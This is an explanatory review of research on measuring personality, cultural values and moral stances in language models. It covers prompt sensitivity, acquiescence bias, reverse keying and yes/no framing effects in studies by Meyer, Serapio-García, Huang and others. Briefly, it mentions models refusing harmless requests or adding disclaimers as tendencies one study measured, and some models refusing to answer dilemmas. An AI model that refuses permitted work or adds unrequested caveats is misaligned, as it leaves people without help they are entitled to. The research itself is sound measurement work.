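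The number doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. The Big Five scales in this test have eight to ten items each, so if the items vary independently, a scale score averaged over them would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The instability is a serious problem for conclusions about single items, but it is a serious problem for trait scores only if the items shift together. Tosato and colleagues report variability by item, which doesn't show whether that happens.

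Three of their other results help a researcher choose what to vary. Reordering the questions made a difference only when the model could see its earlier answers, so a study that asks each item in a new conversation can leave question order out of its multiverse. Seeing earlier answers made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Models that reasoned before answering gave more varied answers, although they usually assigned higher probabilities to the tokens they wrote. This matches the previous section's example of chains of reasoning that end in different answers.

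### Comparing the prompt with the persona

A half-point shift in answers caused by changing the prompt matters little if the personas in a study differ by three points, but it makes the comparison unreliable if they differ by only a quarter of a point. Schwager and colleagues designed the study in *The Unsampled Truth* to measure the effects of prompt and persona on the same scale.

They took five personas from a public collection of invented people. One is a 28-year-old who likes do-it-yourself projects, street photography and yoga, mentors people in her community, and puts off reviewing her finances. Variation between personas counts as signal, since five different people ought to answer differently, while variation across the 625 versions of each prompt described earlier counts as noise, since the versions should all mean the same thing. Every model therefore answered each item under 3,125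 prompts. The 13 models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and they answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad, a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, for a total of almost 2.9 million prompts.

For each prompt, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the five options. They compared pairs of prompts with the 1-Wasserstein distance. If each option's probability is a pile of sand on a line from 1 to 5, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving all the sand by one step counts as 1. Suppose one prompt gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving 0.1 from option 2 to 3, 0.2 from 3 to 4 and 0.1 from 4 to 5 turns the first set into the second, so the distance is 0.4.

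In this example, the average answer also differs by 0.4, from 3.0 to 3.4. The distance also reflects changes that leave the average the same. A model that always answers 3 and a model that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half both average 3, but the distance between them is 2.

Averaged over all pairs of equivalent prompts on the Big Five items, the distances were as follows for the smallest and largest model in each family:

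| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Probability on invalid answers, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 14B) | 1.05 | 0.58 | 2.2% |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 14B) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 31.3% |
| Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 14.5% |

Larger models were more stable in two of the four families but not in the others. The last column matters because rescaling can turn tiny probabilities into a normal-looking answer, as the previous section explained. Invalid answers don't explain the instability, since Qwen3-14B would almost always have given a valid answer and was about as unstable as the others.

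The Qwen models were most sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the option symbols. A small effect isn't always a good sign. Changing certain parts of the prompt hardly affected some of the smallest models, which the researchers attribute to a failure to process those parts. A model that answers 5 to everything would likewise have a distance of 0 and a perfectly flat specification curve.

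To compare the prompt with the persona, Schwager and colleagues worked out how much of the variation each component explains. For a component such as the instruction, let T be the total variation among the 3,125 sets of probabilities, based on squared distances, and W the variation that remains among prompts with the same instruction. The instruction's share is

R² = (T − W) / T

The artifact share of explained variation then compares the four components that shouldn't matter with the persona, which should:

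artifact share = (R² of instruction + symbols + item wording + persona wording) / (the same sum + R² of persona)

Suppose the instruction explains 12% of the variation, the symbols 8%, the item wording 3%, the persona wording 2% and the choice of persona 25%. Together they explain 50% of the total variation, and the first four account for 25 of those 50 points, so the artifact share is 25/50, or 50%. The rest of the total variation comes from combinations of components, such as a symbol set that changes the answers only under one instruction.

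Schwager and colleagues report that the artifact share exceeded 50% for most models and most items. The persona's influence grew with model size, but some Big Five items still had an artifact share above 50% at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

These figures are not as bad as they look, because the artifact share combines four components and compares them with one, the persona. If all five explained the same amount, the artifact share would be 80%. In the example above, the persona explains twice as much as any other component, and the share is still 50%. The result also depends on how different the personas are. A description that covers photography, yoga and unpaid bills contains little information about manipulativeness, so even a perfect model would have almost no basis for answering the Dark Triad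 items differently from one such persona to the next. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that sparse personas may have inflated the artifact share. More distinct personas, such as one described as extremely shy and another as the life of the party, would probably have lowered it.

These objections don't affect the ranking of the four nuisance components, in which instructions and symbols usually ranked above rewording. Most of the instructions were adapted from prompts in published studies, so two such studies of the same model could disagree because of their instructions alone.

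### A ratio of noise to signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, made a similar comparison for a different kind of claim, that models resemble particular cultures. Researchers often support such claims with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to place countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad put 12 models on the map with 30 prompts each, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling the model that it is an ordinary person. For each model and question they calculated

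noise-to-signal ratio = (s_seed + s_prompt) / s_culture

where s_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt runs ten times, s_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and s_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that one answer from the model is too noisy to distinguish it from the average model.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that could be scored. For GPT-4o it was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and for the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts than under the standard one, so a study that used only the standard prompt would have reported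 an unusual answer as the model's view. Every model that answered enough questions still landed in the self-expression half of the map, so the broad direction held, as it did with the Political Compass.

The threshold is strict because Nguyen and Ahmad chose to add the two sources of noise, which gives an upper limit. If s_seed is 0.2, s_prompt is 0.5 and s_culture is 0.6, the ratio is 1.17 and the pair fails. If the sources are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.54 here, so the ratio would be 0.90 and the pair would pass. The ratio also applies only to a single answer. Averaging over 30 prompts would reduce the prompt noise from 0.5 to about 0.09, if we can treat the prompts as a random sample of reasonable ones. So a failing ratio is a good reason not to trust one prompt, but an average over many prompts may still be reliable.

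Nguyen and Ahmad stress that a passing ratio doesn't show that the answers reflect culture. Four models always gave the highest rating on the homosexuality question, and this consistency helped give the question a low median ratio. Such answers could come from a strong opinion or from a fixed preference for the top of the scale.

### What averaging over versions removes

A multiverse analysis shows whether results are fragile and which choices make them so. Averaging over the versions can correct the results, but it removes only the effects of choices that the versions vary. Schwager and colleagues never reversed the answer options, so averaging over all 625 of their versions would not remove the preference for the last option that Rupprecht and colleagues found in all nine of their models.

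The average also depends on which versions the researcher puts on the list. Shuffling doesn't have this problem, because a list of options has a fixed number of orders, but nobody can write down every reasonable instruction. Suppose X's lead over Y in agreeableness averages +0.4 with each of three numeral label sets and −0.2 with each of two letter sets. The average over all five sets is +0.16. If the researcher adds three more letter sets that also give −0.2, the average drops to +0.03, although neither model has changed. Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious* that researchers can usually defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them, and this also applies to choosing what to include in a multiverse. Linde and colleagues therefore advise researchers to commit to the list publicly before they see any results.

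Rewordings also do not all mean the same thing. Nguyen and Ahmad first reworded the question on the importance of God because one model refused to answer the original. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95. They argue that researchers should keep a borrowed survey's exact wording, since paraphrases can change which questions are least reliable. This conflicts with treating paraphrases as interchangeable. Keeping a question's wording fixed makes sense when a study compares models with people, because the people answered that wording. The instruction and the option symbols are easier to vary without changing what the question asks.

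To reduce the number of questions, Linde and colleagues suggest a smaller multiverse of the most important choices, or a random sample of the combinations. In the example of X and Y, 100 versions chosen at random would take 2,400 questions instead of 12,000, and would typically estimate the share of versions in which X is ahead to within about 5 percentage points.

The larger gap is that Schwager and colleagues have not tested their averages against people's answers. If a model misrepresents a persona under all 625 prompts, its average will be steady but wrong, and only a comparison with a known answer, such as an assigned trait, would reveal the error.

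## Is there a trait left once the bias is removed?

Removing a bias helps to describe a model only if a trait remains afterwards, and researchers disagree about whether one does. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent psychological profiles of language models are artifacts of the questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues found that some large models give reliable and valid personality scores. Both used the IPIP-NEO, the 300-item Big Five inventory, so different questions can't explain the disagreement.

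### Whether the two averages move together or apart

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from the IPIP-NEO and 24 from a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk-taking. Forty-six models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were commercial, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, which the researchers queried in April and May 2026. Each model answered without a persona and at temperature zero, so it counted as a single respondent. For comparison, the researchers had IPIP-NEO answers from 20,993 people and risk-taking answers from 1,507.

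Their main test uses each respondent's average raw answers to forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R). Suppose three respondents have no bias and trait levels of 2, 3 and 4. Their F averages are 2, 3 and 4, and their R averages are 4, 3 and 2, so one rises as the other falls. If all three instead have a trait level of 3 and biases of −1, 0 and 1, both averages are 2, 3 and 4, so they rise together.

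Real respondents differ in both trait and bias. The covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so a positive correlation means that respondents differ more in bias. The size of the correlation ρ gives the bias's share of the two variances combined:

bias share = var(b) / (var(θ) + var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of +0.6, for example, means a bias share of 80%. The results for models and people had opposite signs on every trait:

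| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, bias's share for models is still 78% to 87%. Random noise can't explain the difference between models and people, because it pulls the correlation toward zero and bias's share toward 50% in both groups.

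### Why reliability depends on the keying

Bias also affects how consistent a scale looks, since it raises the covariance of items keyed the same way and lowers that of oppositely keyed ones. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items on a long scale, the average covariance of two items after reverse-scoring is about

var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² × var(b)

If the trait has a variance of 0.1 and the bias has a variance of 0.4, the average covariance is 0.5 on a scale with only forward-keyed items and 0.1 on a balanced one, so most of the apparent consistency disappears. If the trait variance is 0.4 and the bias variance is 0.1, the average covariance falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

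Across the 29 instruments, the higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between items tended to be, with a correlation of −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychometricians would normally call good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the models' average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha reached −0.52 on one of the tasks. People's answers to balanced instruments stayed consistent.

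The models' pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The conditions differed in whether the model could see earlier items, whether the researchers read its written answer or its token probabilities, and whether the options were in the usual or reversed order. Negation doesn't explain the pattern either. Besides the check on the IPIP-NEO, Meyer and colleagues point to an impulsivity questionnaire in which only one of 30 items has an explicit negation.

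Because of this bias, a single model's profile depends on which items are used. A model with a bias of 0.5 scores one point higher on neuroticism with only the forward-keyed items than with only the reverse-keyed ones.

### Less bias in commercial models

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and absolute bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits and was never significant. Averaged over the instruments with both kinds of item, the absolute bias was 0.23 for commercial models, compared with 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for the average person.

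The figure of 0.09 understates how biased individual people are, because averaging thousands of people's answers cancels opposite biases. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with individual people on the IPIP-NEO. The commercial models' bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median on openness and extraversion. Some of an individual's measured bias is noise, so this comparison may slightly understate the models' bias relative to people's. Still, it suggests that on some traits the latest commercial models in the panel were no more biased than an ordinary person.

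Meyer and colleagues think the bias is probably not a side effect of training models to please their users. Such training should push every model toward agreement, but some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. A tendency to give socially desirable answers would show up in the trait estimates instead of the bias.

### An earlier sceptical case

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument about GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. On a 50-item Big Five test, they subtracted each model's average reverse-scored answer from its average forward-keyed answer, which gives 2b in the additive model. This difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, so b was 0.3 and 0.75 points. Among about a million people who had taken the same test online, the average difference was close to zero.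 GPT-4's difference was larger than 89% of theirs, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Their second experiment had each model answer the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 personas. In human data, the items form five groups that vary together, one for each trait. None of the models' answers showed this structure. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance between people and these models, meaning that the same trait level doesn't lead to the same answers in both populations. Cronbach's alpha for the models' answers was between 0.70 and 0.94, so checking reliability alone would not have revealed the problem.

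The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. When the researchers tested whether each scale measured a single trait, GPT-4's answers fitted about as well as people's (0.74 to 0.78 against 0.79), but both fell short of the acceptable level of 0.95. A more detailed model, with three narrower traits inside each broad one, raised the human fit to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55 or less. The personas may explain some of this. One is a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga and meditates, which gives a model little basis for answering items on assertiveness and sociability differently. Five separate traits may have failed to appear because the prompts contained too little about them.

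### The case that models can have measurable traits

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. They created 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale. Base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, answered inconsistently. For example, the three base versions of Llama 2 had alphas of 0.07 or below. The large instruction-tuned models were far more consistent, and GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B had alphas of at least 0.95 on every trait.

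For GPT-4o, scores on the same trait from the IPIP-NEO and the shorter, 44-item inventory correlated 0.90 on average, while scores on different traits correlated 0.42. The researchers required a gap of at least 0.40 between the two averages. They also checked 11 related measures that a personality score should predict in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, the conscientiousness score correlated 0.74 with the score for valuing achievement.

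Meyer and colleagues say that researchers need to re-examine such reliability figures because unbalanced keying inflates them. This objection hardly affects the IPIP-NEO results, because between 40% and 60% of the items on each of its scales are reverse-keyed. By the formula above, at most 4% of the bias variance then enters the average covariance. An alpha of 0.95 on this inventory must therefore come mainly from something that moves the answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, rather than from a tendency to agree.

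The scales may not be measuring five separate traits. If a biography leads a model to answer as a generally pleasant person, it will score high on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness and low on neuroticism, and all five scales will look reliable. This seems to have happened to some extent, since the correlations between different traits averaged 0.55 for GPT-3.5, too high to meet the researchers' standard.

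Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to change the scores by adding adjectives such as "talkative" or "extremely silent" to the biographies. They used 104 adjectives and nine levels per trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Flan-PaLM 540B's median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. For Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, the difference was only 0.78. A bias that favors high answers can't produce a large shift on a balanced scale, so the bigger models must have been responding to the content of the items.

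The largest model of each family then wrote social media posts as the same characters, and a separate program rated the personality expressed in the text. These ratings correlated 0.67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. The prompts for both tasks contained the same adjectives, so the agreement shows that a model can follow one description consistently in two settings, which doesn't require any personality of its own. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, claims reliable and valid scores only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

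### Models trained to have the same personality

Models can still have traits when the bias share is 81% to 90%. The share depends on how much the models differ in their traits, and companies may all be training their models to be agreeable, careful and calm. Suppose three models all have an agreeableness of 4.2, with biases of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their forward averages are 3.7, 4.2 and 4.7, and their reverse averages are 1.3, 1.8 and 2.3. The correlation between the forward and reverse averages is +1 and the bias share is 100%, even though the models are all very agreeable. Their reliability on a balanced scale would also be zero, because they don't differ in agreeableness.

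Some evidence suggests that training shifts different models' trait scores in the same direction. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher than the base versions on the four traits that people admire and lower on neuroticism. Larger versions of Flan-PaLM also scored higher on agreeableness, with the median rising from 3.33 to 3.89 on the shorter inventory, although scores on the IPIP-NEO changed less.

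We can separate the two explanations by looking at where the averages fall. In the example, the forward averages center on 4.2 and the reverse averages on 1.8. If the models had ignored what the items say, both would center on the same number. Meyer and colleagues report that the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits. This is better evidence against a shared personality than the bias share is, because models trained to be agreeable and calm should score well above the midpoint on agreeableness and well below it on neuroticism.

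It isn't conclusive, though. A strong bias also pulls the trait estimate toward 3, and the midpoint can be a sensible answer. It is reasonable for a program that can't attend parties to choose "Neither Accurate nor Inaccurate" for an item about enjoying them. The panel also gives a model with a billion parameters the same weight as Claude Opus, so it describes open models better than the commercial ones that most people use.

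### Differences that are neither bias nor human traits

Models could also differ in ways that depend on what the items say but don't match the traits the questionnaires were written to measure. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component shared by their 45 questionnaires partly as a willingness to claim inner experience. When they analyzed all six human ratings of the items together, items about inner life were positively related to the component (0.23 in standardized units) and socially desirable items negatively (−0.41). Models from the same company could score very differently on the component, with GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models.

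The formulas for balanced keying can count such a difference as bias, as they do with a person of average height who rejects both "I am tall" and "I am short". A model that denies having feelings might likewise reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and the formulas would give it a negative bias. Some of the bias measured in the panel of 56 models may therefore be a consistent view about what a language model can claim.

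This can't explain all of it. The models' bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30), and the risk instruments include choices between lotteries, which involve no claim about feelings. A model that gives the same number to all 300 items doesn't express a view about itself either. But the third possibility fits well with Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, in which models had individual patterns beyond a constant bias.

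### One model or many respondents

Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different person. Meyer and colleagues treat a model as an individual, because users mostly meet it in its default state, though they consider the question open. Serapio-García and colleagues treat each prompt as a respondent. The two choices can give opposite results from the same models, as these invented extraversion scores show:

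| | No persona | Playing an introvert | Playing an extravert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Model Y | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Personas within either model show large, consistent differences in extraversion. Without personas, the two models show almost no difference, so even a small difference in bias would outweigh any difference in the trait. Both studies could therefore be right about what they measured. The persona results support using a large model to play different kinds of people, while the results without personas count against ranking models by their own extraversion.

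Each design can also miss what its respondents share, whether a trait common to all the models or a bias that one model adds to every persona.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful study would combine the designs by giving many models the same balanced items under several neutral prompts and several personas, then estimating how much trait and bias vary between models and within them. If models have personalities of their own, the differences between their trait estimates should persist across the neutral prompts.

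A simpler check needs only the answers that Meyer and colleagues have already collected. A researcher would split each trait's 60 items into two balanced halves, estimate every model's trait from each half, and correlate the two sets of estimates. The halves could agree even though correlations between single items are near zero, because an average correlation of only 0.05 across 60 items gives an alpha of 0.76. If the halves ranked the models differently, there would be little evidence of personality differences. Separate trait averages for the commercial models would show whether they, too, are near the midpoint.

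Items written for language models could show whether the fault lies with human questionnaires. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. The 240 rating items, about half of them reverse-keyed, formed five groups, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. The first 15 runs gave nearly the same groups as the last 15. So models can differ consistently when the questions are about things they do.

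However, Contreras also measured the same tendencies with 60 scenarios that each offered four responses. The models' ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the ratings, with an average correlation of −0.07. A real trait should appear in both formats, so at least one of them must be measuring something else. He also formed the five groups of rating items from the models' answers, without regard to the intended keying, and kept only the 100 items that fitted the groups best. Acquiescence bias could produce a group in which models that agree with the forward-keyed items also agree with the reverse-keyed ones. Because he has released the answers, other researchers could check this by correlating the forward and reverse averages within each group, as Meyer and colleagues did for the Big Five. Negative correlations would be the best evidence so far that models differ in traits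 of their own, while positive ones would extend the sceptical result to questions written for language models.

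## Can a balanced design hide a bias?

Balanced keying, reversed scales and shuffled options all test for bias by comparing a model's answers to opposite versions of a question. A biased model can still show no gap between the versions if two of its biases pull in opposite directions, or if it has firm opinions on the questions asked.

The best evidence comes from Huang's experiment on yes/no questions. It followed up a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who gave moral dilemmas to people and language models and found that the models leaned toward answering "no". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, rephrasing a question could flip a model's recommendation, and people did not show the same pattern. Huang wanted to know what the models' lean toward "no" consists of.

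The experiment used 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant, 19 of them taken word for word from the earlier study. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered them under various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million prompts. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because several models refused to answer the other two.

### Flipping the verb

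Each question asks "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action or "Do you OPPOSE" it, and tells the model to answer only yes or no. Let p₁ be the probability that the model supports the action when the verb is "approve", which means answering "yes". Let p₂ be the probability that it supports the action when the verb is "oppose", which means answering "no". These two prompts form a flip pair, and give

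z = p₁ + p₂ − 1

b = p₁ − p₂

The stance z runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The bias b, like the lean calculated earlier from Braun's counts, is negative if the model leans toward "no" and positive if it leans toward "yes". Suppose a model supports an action with probability 0.30 under "approve" and 0.80 under "oppose". Then z = 0.10 and b = −0.50. A model that supports the action with probability 0.55 under both verbs has the same stance but no bias.

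The bias of −0.50 could come from the verdict, the word or the position, since all three coincide in a yes/no answer. Huang isolates the effect of position by repeating the flip pair with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Suppose b is −0.50 in the usual order and −0.20 in the reversed one. Averaging the two cancels the effect of position and leaves −0.35, which Huang calls the word term. Half the difference, −0.15, is the position term. The two terms add up to the original −0.50, which Huang calls the apparent bias.

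With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. In the usual order it answered "yes" to only about 5% of the questions, whichever way they pointed. The data are incomplete because Huang's software could read 81% of the model's replies, and only 736 of the 1,728 sets of four matched prompts had a readable answer to all four. But missing replies alone are unlikely to explain a bias this large.

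### Replacing the words with arbitrary labels

The word term still mixes a preference for a word with a preference for a verdict, because "no" always carries the negative verdict. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer with a single letter, "A" for yes or "B" for no, and then swapped the meanings. Combining the two verbs, two letter meanings and two printed orders gives eight prompts per dilemma. A consistent respondent gives the affirmative answer to exactly half of them, since anyone who approves of an action doesn't oppose it. Verdict attachment is twice the share of affirmative answers, minus 1, so it is 0 for a consistent respondent and +1 for one that always gives the affirmative answer.

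The table shows six models with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Apparent bias | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
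| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's large bias nearly disappears with arbitrary labels, so the model favored the word "no" rather than rejection itself. GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased on yes/no questions, even when the verb and the order are balanced, but it gives the affirmative answer about 71% of the time when the answers are letters, so it tends to say both that it approves of an action and that it opposes it.

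Luna's result doesn't depend on the letters. Its verdict attachment was +0.38 with the labels "1" and "2", +0.39 with plus and minus signs, and positive for all five pairs of labels at all three reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent. Its verdict attachment fell from +0.26 to −0.10 with plus and minus signs. An earlier version of Huang's paper, which covered fewer models, concluded that verdict attachment was about zero in every frontier model.

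Each estimate uses only 18 dilemmas, and Huang's simulations suggest that the 95% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. The main contrasts are large enough to remain clear despite this. Luna's estimate of +0.42, for example, has an interval from +0.27 to +0.58. Across all models, 139 of 276 intervals excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

### Is the hidden lean really there on yes/no questions?

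Huang's explanation for Luna is that a balanced yes/no test adds the lean toward a word to the lean toward a verdict, so opposite leans can cancel. Luna's verdict attachment is +0.42, so by this account it would need a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no" to give the word term of −0.03.

Huang's results with other labels don't show such a pull. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned toward "I do" by 0.29. With the Chinese words for yes and no, it had almost no preference (0.02). The English word "no" might be a special case. Alternatively, the affirmative lean might appear only when Luna has to convert its answer into a label. The yes/no test would then be accurate in finding little bias on yes/no questions, and the bias would be specific to the labeled format. Under either explanation, the yes/no test would mislead a researcher who then switched from words to letters.

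The lean also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations, replacing the switch from "approve" to "oppose" with a pair of fully rewritten questions, as Cheung and colleagues had done. "Yes" to one question supports the action, and "yes" to the other supports the alternative. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters. With the other labels Huang tried, it fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of these values could be distinguished from zero. Luna's word term went from −0.03 to −0.29, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from −0.70 to −0.85.

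Ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain these changes. When Huang resent Luna identical prompts some days later, about one answer in seven changed, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. So Luna's +0.42 is a real result for the approve/oppose pair, but it is poor evidence of a general preference for affirmative verdicts.

A lean toward "no" can also be an honest answer. Someone torn between two courses of action can answer "no" to both questions, just as a person of average height is neither tall nor short. Huang gives two good reasons to doubt that this explains Sonnet's lean. First, GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 18, yet only Sonnet had a large word term. Second, an honest "neither" should persist when the labels change, and Sonnet's lean did not. The test with letters is weaker than it looks, because Sonnet gave complete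 sets of readable answers on only 11 dilemmas, but its verdict attachment was also small with numbers (−0.13) and with plus and minus signs (+0.07).

### When a small bias means little

A model's biases should show most on questions where it is undecided. Huang captures this with a formula that links the yes/no answers to the model's graded stance θ, which comes from separate ratings of how acceptable each action is and runs from −1 to +1:

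p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

p₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

The susceptibility m is how far the form of the question shifts the model, measured on the same scale as θ. The decisiveness parameter s is the width of the range of θ over which the model wavers, so when s is small, its answers switch quickly from "against" to "for" as θ passes zero. Suppose m is −0.2 and s is 0.2. On a dilemma with θ = 0, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and b is −0.46. At θ = 0.8, they are 0.95 and 0.99, and b is only −0.04. A questionnaire full of dilemmas like the second would make this model look unbiased.

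In the clearest case, Gemini 3 Flash favored the action in nearly every dilemma, and its apparent bias was −0.03. But only three of the 18 dilemmas were near its tipping point, so the test had little chance of detecting a bias. The fit suggests that the model leans toward "no" and, less strongly, toward the first option, though three dilemmas are too few to rely on.

GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a similar apparent bias of +0.01, but this result is more informative because 17 dilemmas were near the tipping point. The fitted m for the word was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). Huang calls this model genuinely robust in the main text but warns in the supplement that the interval still allows a moderate bias. The verdict attachment of +0.22 is another reason for caution, since it means that even the best-tested case of near-zero bias was biased with letters.

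The formula also shows that a strong bias shrinks the balanced score. If θ is 0.1 and s is 0.2, a model with no bias has z = 0.24. With m = −0.6, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.97, and z falls to 0.05. The balanced score still has the correct sign, but its size barely reflects the model's opinions because the model now gives nearly the same answer to everything, much like a respondent who always answers 5 on a rating scale.

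Since m and s are supposed to describe the model and not the dilemmas, they should predict the model's bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, recording predictions for ten new dilemmas before decoding any yes/no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the actual one was −0.49, while the predicted position term was −0.37 and the actual one was −0.32. However, predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas (−0.33) would have done better than the formula. The formula explains well why small biases can mislead, but there is little evidence yet that it can correct them.

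### What reasoning changed

Models often didn't reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of its calls, and Luna produced none on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used only seven. Researchers who report only the reasoning setting they requested may be describing reasoning that didn't happen.

Where models did reason at length, the large biases shrank. The apparent bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from −0.91 to −0.22, and that of Claude Opus 5 from −0.32 to −0.04. But reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 mini, whose apparent bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort and was still +0.11 at high effort.

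Luna's apparent bias stayed nearly constant (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09) as reasoning effort rose from none to low to high, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. A researcher who looked only at the flip pair would have concluded that reasoning had no effect.

In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort reduced the position term from −0.13 to −0.02 and barely changed the word term. This comparison is less reliable because Huang ran the maximum-effort condition about two weeks after the others, and a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Between June and August, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's preference for a position fell from −0.18 to −0.09 with reasoning off, while the contrast between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. Researchers can detect such changes by repeating some old prompts whenever they add new data.

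### Asking without a yes or no

If the answer format causes the bias, another option is to stop using it. Huang tried this in two ways and compared both with the balanced stance z.

θ comes from graded ratings of how acceptable an action is. Huang used three wordings, two ranges (0 to 10 and 0 to 100) and both directions of the scale, and had the models rate both the action and its alternative, which makes 24 versions of each dilemma. A model's θ for a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, on an axis two units long. The yes/no bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was several times larger. Noise between repetitions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in θ in the typical configuration, so the rest came from the form of the question. The choice between words such as "acceptable" and "right" mattered most, followed by the direction of the scale, while the range hardly mattered.

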